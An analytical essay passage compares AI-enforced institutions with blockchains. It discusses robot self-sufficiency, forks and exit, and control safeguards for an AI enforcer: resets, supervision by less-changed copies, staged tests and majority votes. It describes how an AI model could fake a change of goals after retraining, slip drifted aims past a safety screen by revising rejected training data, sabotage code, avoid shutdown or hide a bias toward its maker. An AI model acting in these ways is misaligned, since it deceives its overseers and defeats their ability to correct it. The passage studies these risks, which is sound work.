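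Force could also keep people at work. Kapp's troops couldn't run the power stations, and they were too few to stand over every worker in Germany. An enforcer with millions of robots and access to everyone's messages might be able to watch every worker, and it could arrest the first few people who talked about a strike before others joined. The plantation economy of the American South depended on enslaved workers, but for most of its history that dependence didn't give them the power to end slavery. W. E. B. Du Bois argued in 1935 that they finally held a kind of general strike during the Civil War, when roughly half a million of them left for the Union side, but by then there was an army nearby that they could go to.

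An enforcer can therefore need people's labour without needing their consent. A *self-sufficient enforcer* needs neither, because it can maintain its power, hardware and security itself. Until an enforcer is self-sufficient, people may be able to stop it by refusing to work. Their chances depend on how many of them are needed, how quickly their absence would matter and whether anyone can force them to work.

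### When AI could keep itself running

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed a demanding definition of self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. An AI population would be self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power lines and buildings. To grow, it would also need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked these abilities at the time, but she thought it might have them within five years and more likely than not within ten.

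The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about robots for years, disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra for the magazine *Asterisk*, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen. The debate is mostly about machines and factories rather than intelligence.

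Cotra and Lee disagree about robots' bodies. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra suspects that they are of little use mainly because their software isn't good enough. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind the human body. Hands are especially hard to copy because they combine fine movement with a dense array of touch sensors. Durability is also a problem, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a person who can work for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first good prototype to the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots needed.

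Lee's best example is Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. He visited it six years before the debate and thought its robots were about to appear everywhere. The technology worked, but the robots were still uncommon by the time of the debate, apparently because repairs and human help reduced already thin profits. Cotra could answer that chips are far more valuable than lunches. Demand for AI chips already exceeds what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can produce, so companies have a strong reason to automate chip production.

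They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra expects companies to train AI on much of that knowledge because it will be profitable, and she thinks future AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

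Cotra and Lee agree that AI will need fewer and fewer people before it needs none. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions. She suggests that later, about a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces might do the few physical tasks that robots can't. Lee thinks a society run this way might be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but only with far more than a thousand workers, because someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile and someone else has to crawl under a particular building to connect a cable. He also hopes that people would refuse to live like that.

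The number of people an enforcer depends on determines who could stop it and how hard they would be to control. Tens of millions of people in many countries can't easily organise a strike, but an enforcer can't easily replace or guard them all either. If it needed only a few hundred, one determined group could cause a crisis by walking out, but the enforcer could also watch them all or pay them so well that none wanted to leave. Cotra makes a related point about AI takeover, that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

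In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of any industry. Machines reach *adequacy* when they can produce something without people, however badly. They reach *parity* when removing the machines would slow the industry down more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed it up. Farming hasn't even reached adequacy, because although tractors have multiplied harvests, output would fall to zero if every farm worker stopped.

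Before adequacy, a long enough strike in the industries that keep AI running would bring down an enforcer. After adequacy, a strike might still ruin the economy, but an enforcer could survive on what little the machines produced. If output of chips and power fell by 95% without people, for example, an enforcer that needed only 2% of normal output for its military robots and AI judges could continue while the population went without. So an enforcer could become self-sufficient well before AI could run the whole economy efficiently, and before Cotra's milestone, which requires AI to keep growing.

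People might not notice when this happened. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are replaceable. She also points out that no company would hand an industry over to machines that were only just adequate, because the loss of output would be enormous. The first real test might therefore be a strike, and the strikers would learn only afterwards whether they still had any power.

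*AGI and Lock-in* avoids the question of dates by assuming AGI, which could also do the technicians' jobs. With enough AGI in use, self-sufficiency follows almost by definition. Even if Lee's median is right, a 50-year wait would do little to weaken the argument, because Finnveden and colleagues have millions of years in mind. They also note that an institution needn't be perfectly stable at the start, since it could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to make itself secure for centuries.

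People would have longer to change their minds if Lee's doubts are justified. If an institution needed human technicians for its first 50 years, a generation could live under its rules and still have some power to end them. If Cotra is right, that period might end before the founders finished their first review.

### The withdrawal of two AI models

For now, people can switch off even the most capable AI systems by giving an order to the company that runs them. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter told the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so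 it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

Anthropic complied, although it thought the order was a mistake. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and removed the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

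The order worked because Anthropic controlled the servers. Rozenshtein explains that when customers use a model over the internet, its weights never leave the company. One letter was therefore enough to cut off every customer. In this respect, today's leading AI models are easier to stop than a blockchain such as Bitcoin. Bitcoin's software and records are on thousands of computers belonging to people in many countries, so no letter could cut off all its users.

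This is strong evidence about how much AI depends on its operators today, but weak evidence about an AI-enforced institution. Nobody had given Fable 5 the job of keeping itself in service or the means to do it. The order also came from a government far more powerful than the company. In MacAskill's recipe, a government like that might be the institution's founder, and would then use its power to keep the enforcer running.

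The episode also gave an escape route only to the people in charge of the Commerce Department. Anthropic's customers had no say in the withdrawal or return of the models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that using export controls effectively turned a supposedly voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models into a licensing scheme. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government still hadn't published the scheme, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

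### Whom a court could order

The letter to Anthropic came from a government department, but a court order works much the same way. A judge names a person or company, tells them what to do, and threatens a fine or prison if they refuse. Oasis's keyholders moved a thief's assets because an English court told them to, and Arbitrum's token holders rewrote a proposal to satisfy a judge in New York. In both cases, the court needed somebody who could change what the code did and who could be punished for refusing.

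If an AI enforcer were self-sufficient, a court might have no suitable person to give orders to. The founders could be dead, or they could have deliberately given up their access so that no one could force them to use it, and the technicians would be gone. A judge could address an order to the AI itself, but a fine wouldn't put pressure on a system that doesn't need money, and the AI can't be imprisoned. The order would work if the AI's constitution required it to obey the court, but the court's power would then come from a right that the founders had written in.

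Courts need others to carry out their orders. In September 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. President Eisenhower sent in paratroopers and took command of the Guard, whose members then had to protect the students they had turned away. The judge's ruling took effect because enough soldiers followed the president. Under an AI-enforced constitution, the AI would control the soldiers, so a court that ruled against the AI would have to ask it to enforce the ruling against itself.

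Courts might keep some influence for as long as the enforcer bought anything from people, because a judge could forbid a repair company to send engineers or a factory to deliver chips. Governments already use this kind of pressure. Before the order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department had used similar letters to stop companies from selling advanced chips to China. But a court order would work only if the supplier feared the court more than the enforcer, and an enforcer that controlled the police could make that unlikely long before it could make its own chips.

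## Forks, exit and an enforcer that can resist them

People who can't stop an enforcer might still be able to leave it. People who leave a blockchain, unlike people who leave a country, can take a copy of the whole system with them. A minority did this after the DAO attack, when they kept the chain on which the attacker still had the money.

### How a fork works

The organisers of a fork copy the software and the records, and either change a rule or refuse a change that everyone else is making. Then they have to persuade other people that the copy is worth something.

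Bitcoin is easy to copy because its software is public and its entire ledger fits on an ordinary hard drive. *Bitcoin Holders Prepare for Matching eCash (ECX) Balances as Multi-Phase Hard Fork* (Faridi, 2026) describes a fork that was getting under way in August 2026. Its leader, the longtime Bitcoin contributor Paul Sztorc, planned to copy Bitcoin's transaction history into a new network named eCash, where anyone who owned bitcoin could claim an equal amount of the new coin. The original chain would continue unchanged, so Sztorc didn't need the agreement of Bitcoin's developers or miners.

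Changing a rule also takes little work. In 2011, Litecoin's founder took Bitcoin's code and raised the maximum number of coins, among other changes, but started with an empty ledger. Berg and Berg (2020), in *Exit, voice, and forking*, call this a coin fork, as opposed to a modification fork, which keeps the shared history. Because coins from before a modification fork exist on both chains, the new chain starts with many owners who have some reason to hope it succeeds, whereas a coin fork has to find its first owners.

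Persuading people to join a fork is much harder than copying the code, because their willingness to accept its coin can't be copied. But no one on a blockchain has the authority to forbid a fork. Yeung and Galindo Chacon (2019), in *Why do public blockchains need formal and effective internal governance mechanisms?*, explain this using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that a modern legal system needs a "rule of recognition", a shared test of which rules count as law. Public blockchains have none. Yeung and Galindo Chacon regard following the longest chain as a habit that Bitcoin's designer expected the payments to miners to produce, not as a rule of recognition. Some miners have backed a rival chain because they believed in its rules.

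Yeung and Galindo Chacon consider forking a serious weakness, and they doubt that large communities will rely on a system that may split over any dispute. Somebody who fears lock-in could see it as a safeguard. An AI-enforced institution would remove that safeguard, since its central judge would decide which rules counted and its police would accept the decision.

### What nobody can copy

Some of what people own on a blockchain is only a claim on something held elsewhere. In August 2022, Ethereum was about to replace its miners with validators, and some miners wanted to continue the old chain. By then Ethereum's users held over $45 billion of USDC, Circle's dollar token. If the chain split, someone with 1,000 USDC would have 1,000 tokens on each side, but Circle would still have only $1,000 in reserve for them. Circle declared in *USDC and Ethereum's Upcoming Merge* (2022) that USDC could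 exist only as a single valid "version" and that it would support only the new chain. Tether soon made the same choice. Locke (2022), in *Stablecoin giants Circle, Tether back Ethereum's 'merge'*, called this a bad sign for those who wanted a fork. Some miners forked anyway, and by the end of the year their coin was worth less than 1% as much as ether.

*Disruptive Secession Displaced*, a study of forks on the largest networks, finds that hard forks have become less common as a way of leaving as networks have matured. Leaving becomes harder for everybody each time a business invests in a particular network or an issuer commits to one chain, so hard forks are not the easy exit that early writers took them to be. People who want different rules now tend to copy the code into a new network or build a separate network on top of an existing one. The founders of an AI-enforced institution could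 similarly make leaving harder without forbidding it, by making savings and medical care depend on the institution's recognition.

Berg and Berg apply the idea of forking to countries too. The British settlers who founded Sydney in 1788 brought English law with them but changed parts of it. For instance, convicts in the colony could own property and sue, while felons in Britain could not. But the settlers took the land from the 750,000 to 800,000 people who already lived in Australia. In 1893 a group of socialists left Australia and founded New Australia, a colony in Paraguay, where they intended to own everything in common and to admit only white settlers. Their leader, William Lane, had tried and failed to get land in Australia, and he could go ahead only because Paraguay's government wanted immigrants.

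New Australia and an offshoot probably never had more than 350 people between them, and by 1897 the original colony had almost entirely returned to private property. Berg and Berg blame the rules Lane chose, while others have blamed poverty or Lane himself. One failure isn't enough to tell who is right. In both colonies, though, the founders could copy laws from memory but had to get land from people who already had it.

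| What leavers want to take | What copying gives them | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and software | A complete copy | People who will follow the rules |
| Records of a blockchain's own coins | A complete copy | People who will accept the coins |
| Tokens backed by dollars | The records alone | The dollars |
| An AI model's weights | A complete copy, once they have access | Chips and electricity |
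| Land, factories and weapons | Nothing | The means to buy, build or seize them |

### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, voting or protesting, which he called voice. He worried that exit could weaken voice. When Nigeria's railways performed badly, the customers most likely to complain switched to lorries, so the railways had little reason to improve.

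Berg and Berg treat forking as a further option, in which a group leaves and takes the existing institutions along. The possibility of a fork can also help people who stay. Pearson (2017), in *You Want Democracy?*, argues that simply having the option gives users power, and *Blockchain networks as constitutional and competitive polycentric orders* similarly argues that protocols change in response to users' threats to leave. In 2017, for example, many Bitcoin miners had been holding up an upgrade for months. Some users announced that from 1 August their software would reject blocks from any miner who didn't support it, and the miners began supporting it in July. A deal between large Bitcoin companies also encouraged this, so the threat may not have been decisive. People who wanted larger blocks instead of the upgrade left on 1 August and founded Bitcoin Cash.

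Hirschman later found both effects in East Germany. More than 2.5 million people left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. It later expelled some of its critics to West Germany, which left fewer people at home to organise a protest. But when Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria in 1989, tens of thousands suddenly left, which helped prompt those who remained to protest, and the Wall fell that November.

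A threat to leave is most useful against someone who needs the people leaving. Bitcoin's miners needed users who would accept their coins, and East Germany needed its doctors and engineers. A self-sufficient enforcer would need neither users nor workers. People who left could still set an example, as the West did for the Soviet Union. *AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. But the West's example worked by changing officials' minds, and AI officials that remained aligned with the constitution presumably wouldn't change theirs on seeing that people elsewhere were happier.

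### What an enforcer could do to people who leave

Blockchain operators have few ways to punish people who leave. Early in 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain for social media, and many users who objected made a copy named Hive. On 20 May, Steem's validators (called witnesses) adopted a hard fork that seized tokens from 64 accounts, most of them connected with the split. Lawyers for the owners put the total at 23.6 million tokens, according to CoinDesk (2020). In their *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* (2020), the validators invited proposals to exempt particular accounts. They could not seize the coins that the same people held on Hive.

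An AI enforcer would have more options. If its perception were as good as its designers hoped, it could notice people preparing to leave and warn them of the penalty. It could then refuse them chips or fuel, and use force if they went ahead. Its threats might also be more credible than a human ruler's. A king who has promised to burn a rebel town may lose his nerve, but the founders could design an AI that always carried out such a threat.

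Finnveden and colleagues ask how much of this a dominant institution would really need. They suggest that it might only have to watch people closely enough to prevent three things:

- Anyone else building weapons of mass destruction.
- Anyone else building an institution of similar economic or military strength.
- Anyone leaving its domain to settle uninhabited parts of space.

The weapons matter because the institution would have so many backups that only worldwide destruction could end it. A rival would matter because the institution would no longer be dominant, although an army of that size would be hard to build in secret. People who reached another star could build a civilisation there that eventually became strong enough to threaten the institution. This would not be a concern if the institution had already claimed everything within reach.

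Finnveden and colleagues call this part of their argument more speculative than their claim that full control is possible. If they are right, a dominant institution could tolerate considerable exit. A religious community could live apart under its own customs, as the Amish do in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that they could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A village could even copy the institution's whole legal code, change it and hold its own trials. These would be real freedoms, and many people might want no more than that. But they would last only as long as the institution permitted them, because the three forbidden things include nearly every means a community could use to defend itself if that permission ended.

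### A stolen copy of the enforcer

The enforcing AI's weights are the most valuable thing that people leaving an institution could copy perfectly. Suppose an institution runs ten million copies of its AI, and a technician smuggles the weights out to dissidents. The dissidents then have the same judge as the institution, including everything it learned from the founders.

The dissidents would first have to retrain the model to change its goals. Litecoin's founder could find the maximum number of coins in Bitcoin's code and replace it, but a neural network has no line of code that contains the constitution. Retraining may well be possible, since people already strip the safety training from openly published models at little cost, but it would be hard to check that it had worked. A model that retained its old goals might pretend to have changed, then contact the institution at the first opportunity.

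The dissidents would also need hardware. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. If an AI could use that power as well as a brain does, one would cost about $88,000 a year to run, and 1,000 would cost about $88 million. They expect computing to get much cheaper, but that would help the institution as well, and its ten million copies would outnumber the dissidents' 1,000 by 10,000 to one. The institution could also watch everyone who sold or rented out chips.

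Finally, the new judge would need someone to carry out its orders. An exchange can list a forked coin within days, but the institution's robots would check where an order came from and ignore any from the copy, much as a node ignores a block that breaks its rules. The dissidents would have copied the constitution and the AI that interprets it, but they would still lack the robots, the power stations and the institution's authority over both.

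The dissidents might get more use from the copy by studying it. They could search in private for a message that makes it misjudge a situation, then send that message to millions of identical originals. Finnveden and colleagues see cybersecurity as the main uncertainty in the claim that a dominant institution could stop others from gathering destructive power. They think some hacks might do more damage in a world with highly centralised power than in a decentralised one. An attack like this might give the dissidents a chance to take over the existing country, though not to form their own.

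Copying the weights could produce a real fork if the thief is another state that already has what can't be copied, namely data centres and an army. That state would save the years of work needed to develop the AI, and its own forces would follow the new judge.

### Whether one institution would be dominant

The argument about dominant institutions leaves out a second strong state. Finnveden and colleagues ask whether an institution that is already dominant could stay that way, and give much less attention to how it would become dominant. MacAskill offers a reason one might in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, also from Forethought. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, capabilities could grow so fast that a small lead soon becomes decisive.

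The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone would take over in this way. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he accepts that AI could be immortal but denies that immortality brings power. He points out that biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that could produce permanent rule is one where a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of that.

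If Hanson is right, competition might change an order that nobody inside it could. Finnveden and colleagues give an example that supports his view. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but when an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government had a strong reason to rearm. A country whose AI enforced a similar ban might come under the same pressure from better-armed neighbours.

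Finnveden and colleagues argue that most of the world's powers might set up the institution together, so their case doesn't rely on the sudden leap that Hanson criticises. They admit that agreement would be a much bigger obstacle than expense, though AI that could enforce a compromise might make agreement easier than it is now. They also point out that a world government has not been technically feasible for long, so the lack of one so far is only weak evidence that nobody will create one.

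MacAskill also replies that, even without a world government, one country could lock in a constitution at home and then keep a stable share of global power. This would be easiest under *defence dominance*, when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome it. MacAskill thinks more advanced technology could make the advantage permanent, especially between star systems. Several powers might then each keep their own order indefinitely, without competition forcing any of them to change it.

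Hanson also describes a slower process, in which competition favours some values over others and could change an order even if nobody conquered it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken this process, because AI systems might be equally good at engineering or war whatever their final goals. A state devoted to one religion could then have generals as able as those of its secular neighbour. This argument is weaker when a constitution forbids something useful. A state that halted all research to keep its values stable would fall behind, and unless defence was very easy, it might have to change its constitution or lose its territory.

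Both sides expect competition to return eventually. Hanson expects the first serious encounter with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues also expect a wait of billions of years. This is a good objection to saying that a bad order would last "forever", but it would be little comfort to anyone living under one.

MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries reflecting on its values before it settles anything, and he favours limits on how dominant any one country can become. He recognises the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson's most practical objection is that a body strong enough to restrain everybody else would itself be dangerous, and that values would probably converge much faster under it than through competition. A world authority that kept every country's borders open could also close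 them. People who value exit therefore have some reason to prefer several independent powers even to a well-meaning world authority, although several powers can also fight a war.

### Which balance of power leaves an exit

Even when there are several powers, people can leave only if their own government can't or won't hold them and another will take them in. Defence dominance would protect a refuge, because the old government couldn't invade to get its people back, but it would also stop foreign armies from freeing those who couldn't get out. East Germany kept most of its citizens in for 28 years, although West Germany would have welcomed them.

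The powers might also agree to return each other's fugitives. In 1850 the US Congress required officials in the free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Many went on to Canada, where British law protected them. If every power signed such an agreement and AI enforced it, a fugitive would have nowhere to go, however many countries there were.

Exit is therefore most likely to survive where at least two powers can defend themselves, their rules differ, and at least one of them admits outsiders and refuses to send them back. Individuals could then escape an order, though it might continue without them. A group that wanted to found a new order would need more, such as a power willing to give it land and chips, as Paraguay gave land to Lane.

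Such a balance might have to exist early, because rulers who are secure for only a few years can use that time to become secure for longer. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. People who hoped to leave would have their best chance at the start, before the rulers found and closed the remaining ways out. Blockchain users don't face this deadline, since anyone who keeps a copy of the ledger can start a fork years later.

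## Whether an AI enforcer would itself stay fixed

Rulers who had closed every way out of their order would still depend on their enforcer continuing to share their aims. A smart contract avoids this problem because it has no aims and every node runs the same precise, public code. An AI acquires its aims in training, and further training can change those aims. They are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret reliably. An AI enforcer could therefore be less fixed than code, which might give some hope to people who want a way out.

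### What error correction preserves

*AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, treats storing an AI for a very long time as the easy part. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and restores the majority value at each check, the chance of an error drops to about 3 in a million. Better error-correcting codes give the same protection with less storage. This assumes that errors are independent, so the copies need to be far apart.

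Error correction keeps an AI's stored numbers unchanged and its calculations correct. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it can't prevent unwelcome changes that result from processing data correctly.

An AI can surprise its founders even if its weights never change. Suppose they tell it to protect every citizen's right to vote, and they test it on millions of cases. A century later, people learn to make digital copies of themselves, and somebody with 10,000 copies demands 10,000 votes. The founders never tested the AI on this question, and its answer might have appalled them. Error correction wouldn't flag the answer, because the AI made no errors in computing it.

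An enforcer also has to learn about the world, and learning may change what it aims at. People seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which experience gradually changes. If an AI's values are like that, experience could change them too. Its goals also depend on its concepts, so if its idea of a citizen changes, so does its goal of protecting citizens. An AI that stored its goals separately, for example as a formula for scoring outcomes, could learn without changing them, but today's language models don't store goals that way.

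Drift may still be rarer in AI than in people. Hunger, age and social pressure all change what people want, probably because such changes helped our ancestors reproduce. Designers who understood how training shapes an AI's goals could build one whose goals don't change in these ways. Finnveden and colleagues think drift might be exceptionally rare, but they can't be confident of that, so they propose several safeguards.

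### Resets, supervisors and tests

The simplest safeguard is to return each working copy to its original state from time to time. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of drifting each year. After 50 years without a reset, almost 40% of copies would have drifted, but if the institution reset all of them every January, the share would never exceed about 1%. A reset also erases whatever the copy has learned, so it suits a guard better than a scientist. (It would raise severe ethical problems if anyone did it to a human mind, and Finnveden and colleagues note that AI systems may have morally important interests too.)

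For work that takes years of study, one proposal is to have copies of the AI that have changed less supervise it. An AI engineer might spend a decade on a new kind of reactor while copies that had spent far less time on the subject approved or rejected each design. The supervisors couldn't judge every detail, but they would only need to recognise a design that endangered the institution. That becomes harder as the work moves further from what they know.

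The institution would also test copies in staged situations, such as a crisis in which a copy could seize power. The testers would be at least as capable as the copy, so they could anticipate any clue that might reveal a test. But some situations, such as one that unfolds over decades, are too expensive to stage. A copy that recognised such a situation as real could behave badly after passing every test. For these cases, Finnveden and colleagues recommend close supervision and tools for reading the AI's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough.

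None of these methods can distinguish corruption from improvement. If an AI concluded after years of study that the founders had been wrong to ban a religion, its supervisors would report drift and reset it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards would block changes that come from reflection, and they hope many founders would want to allow such changes. They also suggest that all institutions that take philosophy seriously might end up behaving similarly, for instance because there are moral truths to discover. If so, only an institution that refused to investigate certain questions could stick to whatever its founders had written.

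### Voting and shared flaws

Majority votes reduce the errors caused by drift that affects copies at random. If three copies are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time (0.1³), so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose half of each copy's errors come from a flaw they all share. In 5% of cases, every copy is wrong together. In the rest, they err independently, just often enough that each copy's overall error rate is still 10%.

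| Copies voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

A vote among a million copies would still be wrong 5% of the time. If the copies shared all their errors, voting would correct none of them. Copies of a single AI would share any flaws left by its training, so a vote would correct only errors that arose in individual copies after training.

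The institution could instead train several different models, which would share fewer flaws. But different models interpret the same rule differently, as He and colleagues found with Anthropic's principles, so the founders would have to decide which model's interpretation counted. It would be hard to have both a largely uniform interpretation and much protection against shared mistakes.

One wrong majority decision wouldn't normally end the institution. If it decided 1,000 difficult cases a year with three independent judges, each wrong 10% of the time, it would get about 28 of them wrong. It could survive those errors, as human courts do. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for accidental mistakes. Its argument requires only that aligned AI systems never deliberately act to bring the institution down.

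### Small risks over long periods

The more important risk for lock-in is the yearly chance of a failure from which the institution never recovers. At a steady 0.1% a year, the institution would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.999^1,000) and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need to cut the risk to about 1 in 9.5 million a year.

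Nobody could confirm such a low risk by watching the institution work, because even with a 1% risk of failure each year, it would have a 37% chance of completing its first century without one.

But the risk might not be steady. The institution could learn from near misses, and there may be a design that nearly eliminates the danger. Suppose we think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or practically zero. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 50%, almost entirely because the risk might be practically zero. If the institution survives its first 1,000 years, the probability that its risk is practically zero rises from 50% to about 73%.

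So whether an order could last for millions of years depends mostly on whether anyone can bring the risk close to zero. Finnveden and colleagues know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. People who only need an enforcer for decades needn't settle the question, because a steady risk of 0.1% a year would still give it a 95% chance of lasting through a 50-year treaty.

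### Evidence from current models

AI developers are still far from achieving that kind of reliability. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of leading models acting as autonomous agents, with failures that include sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling. In some experiments, models have also acted to avoid being shut down or modified.

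Other failures are much harder to notice. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that when users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, the company that makes it. It didn't do this if they mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it didn't disclose the bias. An AI judge with a similar bias towards its founders could look fair in each case taken alone, and a vote among its copies would reproduce the bias.

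An institution that relies on a standard test can also approve a model that still misbehaves. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026), a research digest, covers three remedies, including mixing in other training data. All three suppressed the problem on the standard test, but it came back when prompts resembled the original bad training data.

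An AI-enforced institution would also have to check the material it used to train successors. If its AI systems wrote that material, a system whose aims had already drifted might try to pass them on. It could submit stories that looked harmless, see which ones a safety screen rejected, and revise those until they got through. Even a screen that caught 99% of such attempts would probably let one through eventually, so the institution would have to treat repeated rejections as a warning.

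Some evidence is also encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, and the best of these significantly reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Anthropic, where the work took place, cautioned that such evaluations are only proxies for real misalignment. Nobody had tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and an enforcer that kept learning for centuries would undergo something similar.

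All this evidence concerns companies that release new models every few months. A dominant institution would have an easier task in some ways. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it would need only about human-level AI. It could ban better rival systems and then use safe methods that are far too slow for a company. It could also accept an AI whose values only resembled the founders'. The founders of a weapons ban might not mind an odd ruling on a borderline device if the AI stopped every obvious weapon. These are good reasons not to project today's failure rates far into the future, but they don't show how anyone would reach a risk of 1 in 9.5 million a year.

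### Failures beneath the rules

Code isn't perfectly fixed either, because it depends on other software and on mathematics. People run Ethereum nodes with several different programs, which are all supposed to give the same results. Sanso (2025), in *CVE-2025-30147*, describes a bug in one of them, Besu, that could have made its nodes disagree with the rest about a cryptographic calculation. Another program, Nethermind, did give a different result on a test network. *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* recounts that the developers concluded the specification was misleading and decided to change both it and Nethermind. The Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (2026) describes a missing check that could have made two parts of the Scroll network disagree similarly.

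People could fix these bugs because they could update the software. Nobody can repair Tornado Cash, the service that hides where ether comes from, in the same way. A user deposits ether and later withdraws it to a different address with a mathematical proof that the withdrawal matches some deposit, without revealing which one. The proof relies on an elliptic curve called BN254, which is used to build problems that are easy to set but meant to be practically impossible to solve. If somebody learned to forge the proofs, the contract would pay out other people's money.

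Researchers had known for years that the curve BN254 fell short of its intended strength of 128 bits, at which an attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An earlier audit, Zellic's *BN254 security level*, put its strength at around 102 bits, which makes an attack about 67 million times easier, though Zellic saw no immediate danger. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, said that people should treat the curve as insecure. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the warning was about attacks with today's computers, not only future quantum ones.

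The Foundation told Tornado Cash users to move their money out over the following weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Tornado Cash Users Move Ether After BN254 Security Warning* (2026), the Foundation reported no theft, described no working attack, and said Ethereum and ordinary wallets were unaffected. The problem is that Tornado Cash's existing contracts have the curve built in and nobody can replace it, so the code will keep running exactly as it did on its first day.

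The warning came a day after Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers using unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some internet security systems. They withheld the methods. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe*, reports that Buterin also doubts BLS12-381, the curve validators use to sign blocks. He thought, based on unverified rumours, that an attack on it might be "within nation-state reach". Zcash, another blockchain, had switched to that curve because of the earlier worries about BN254. Ethereum's developers now plan to move towards hash-based cryptography, which doesn't use elliptic curves.

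An AI enforcer would also rely on cryptography, for example to prove that an order to a robot was genuine. If that cryptography were broken, someone else could command the robots. Unlike Tornado Cash's contracts, a capable enforcer could notice the danger and install better cryptography. In this respect it would be sturdier than code because it was less fixed. But it would have to switch before an attacker struck, and the founders would have to let it replace parts of its own security system without also enabling it to alter their rules.

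### What a ledger could secure

Some people propose using a blockchain to hold the rules that AI must follow. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a "constitutional ledger" for AI agents that do business with each other. It would permanently record each agent's identity, the contracts that govern it and the results of disputes. Special hardware would certify which program an agent was running. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose own blockchain would provide the ledger.

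Founders of an AI-enforced institution could similarly use a ledger to publish a fingerprint of the constitution, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single letter. A citizen could then check centuries later that the official text was the original. The founders could do the same for the AI's weights, which would no longer match the record if somebody secretly retrained the AI.

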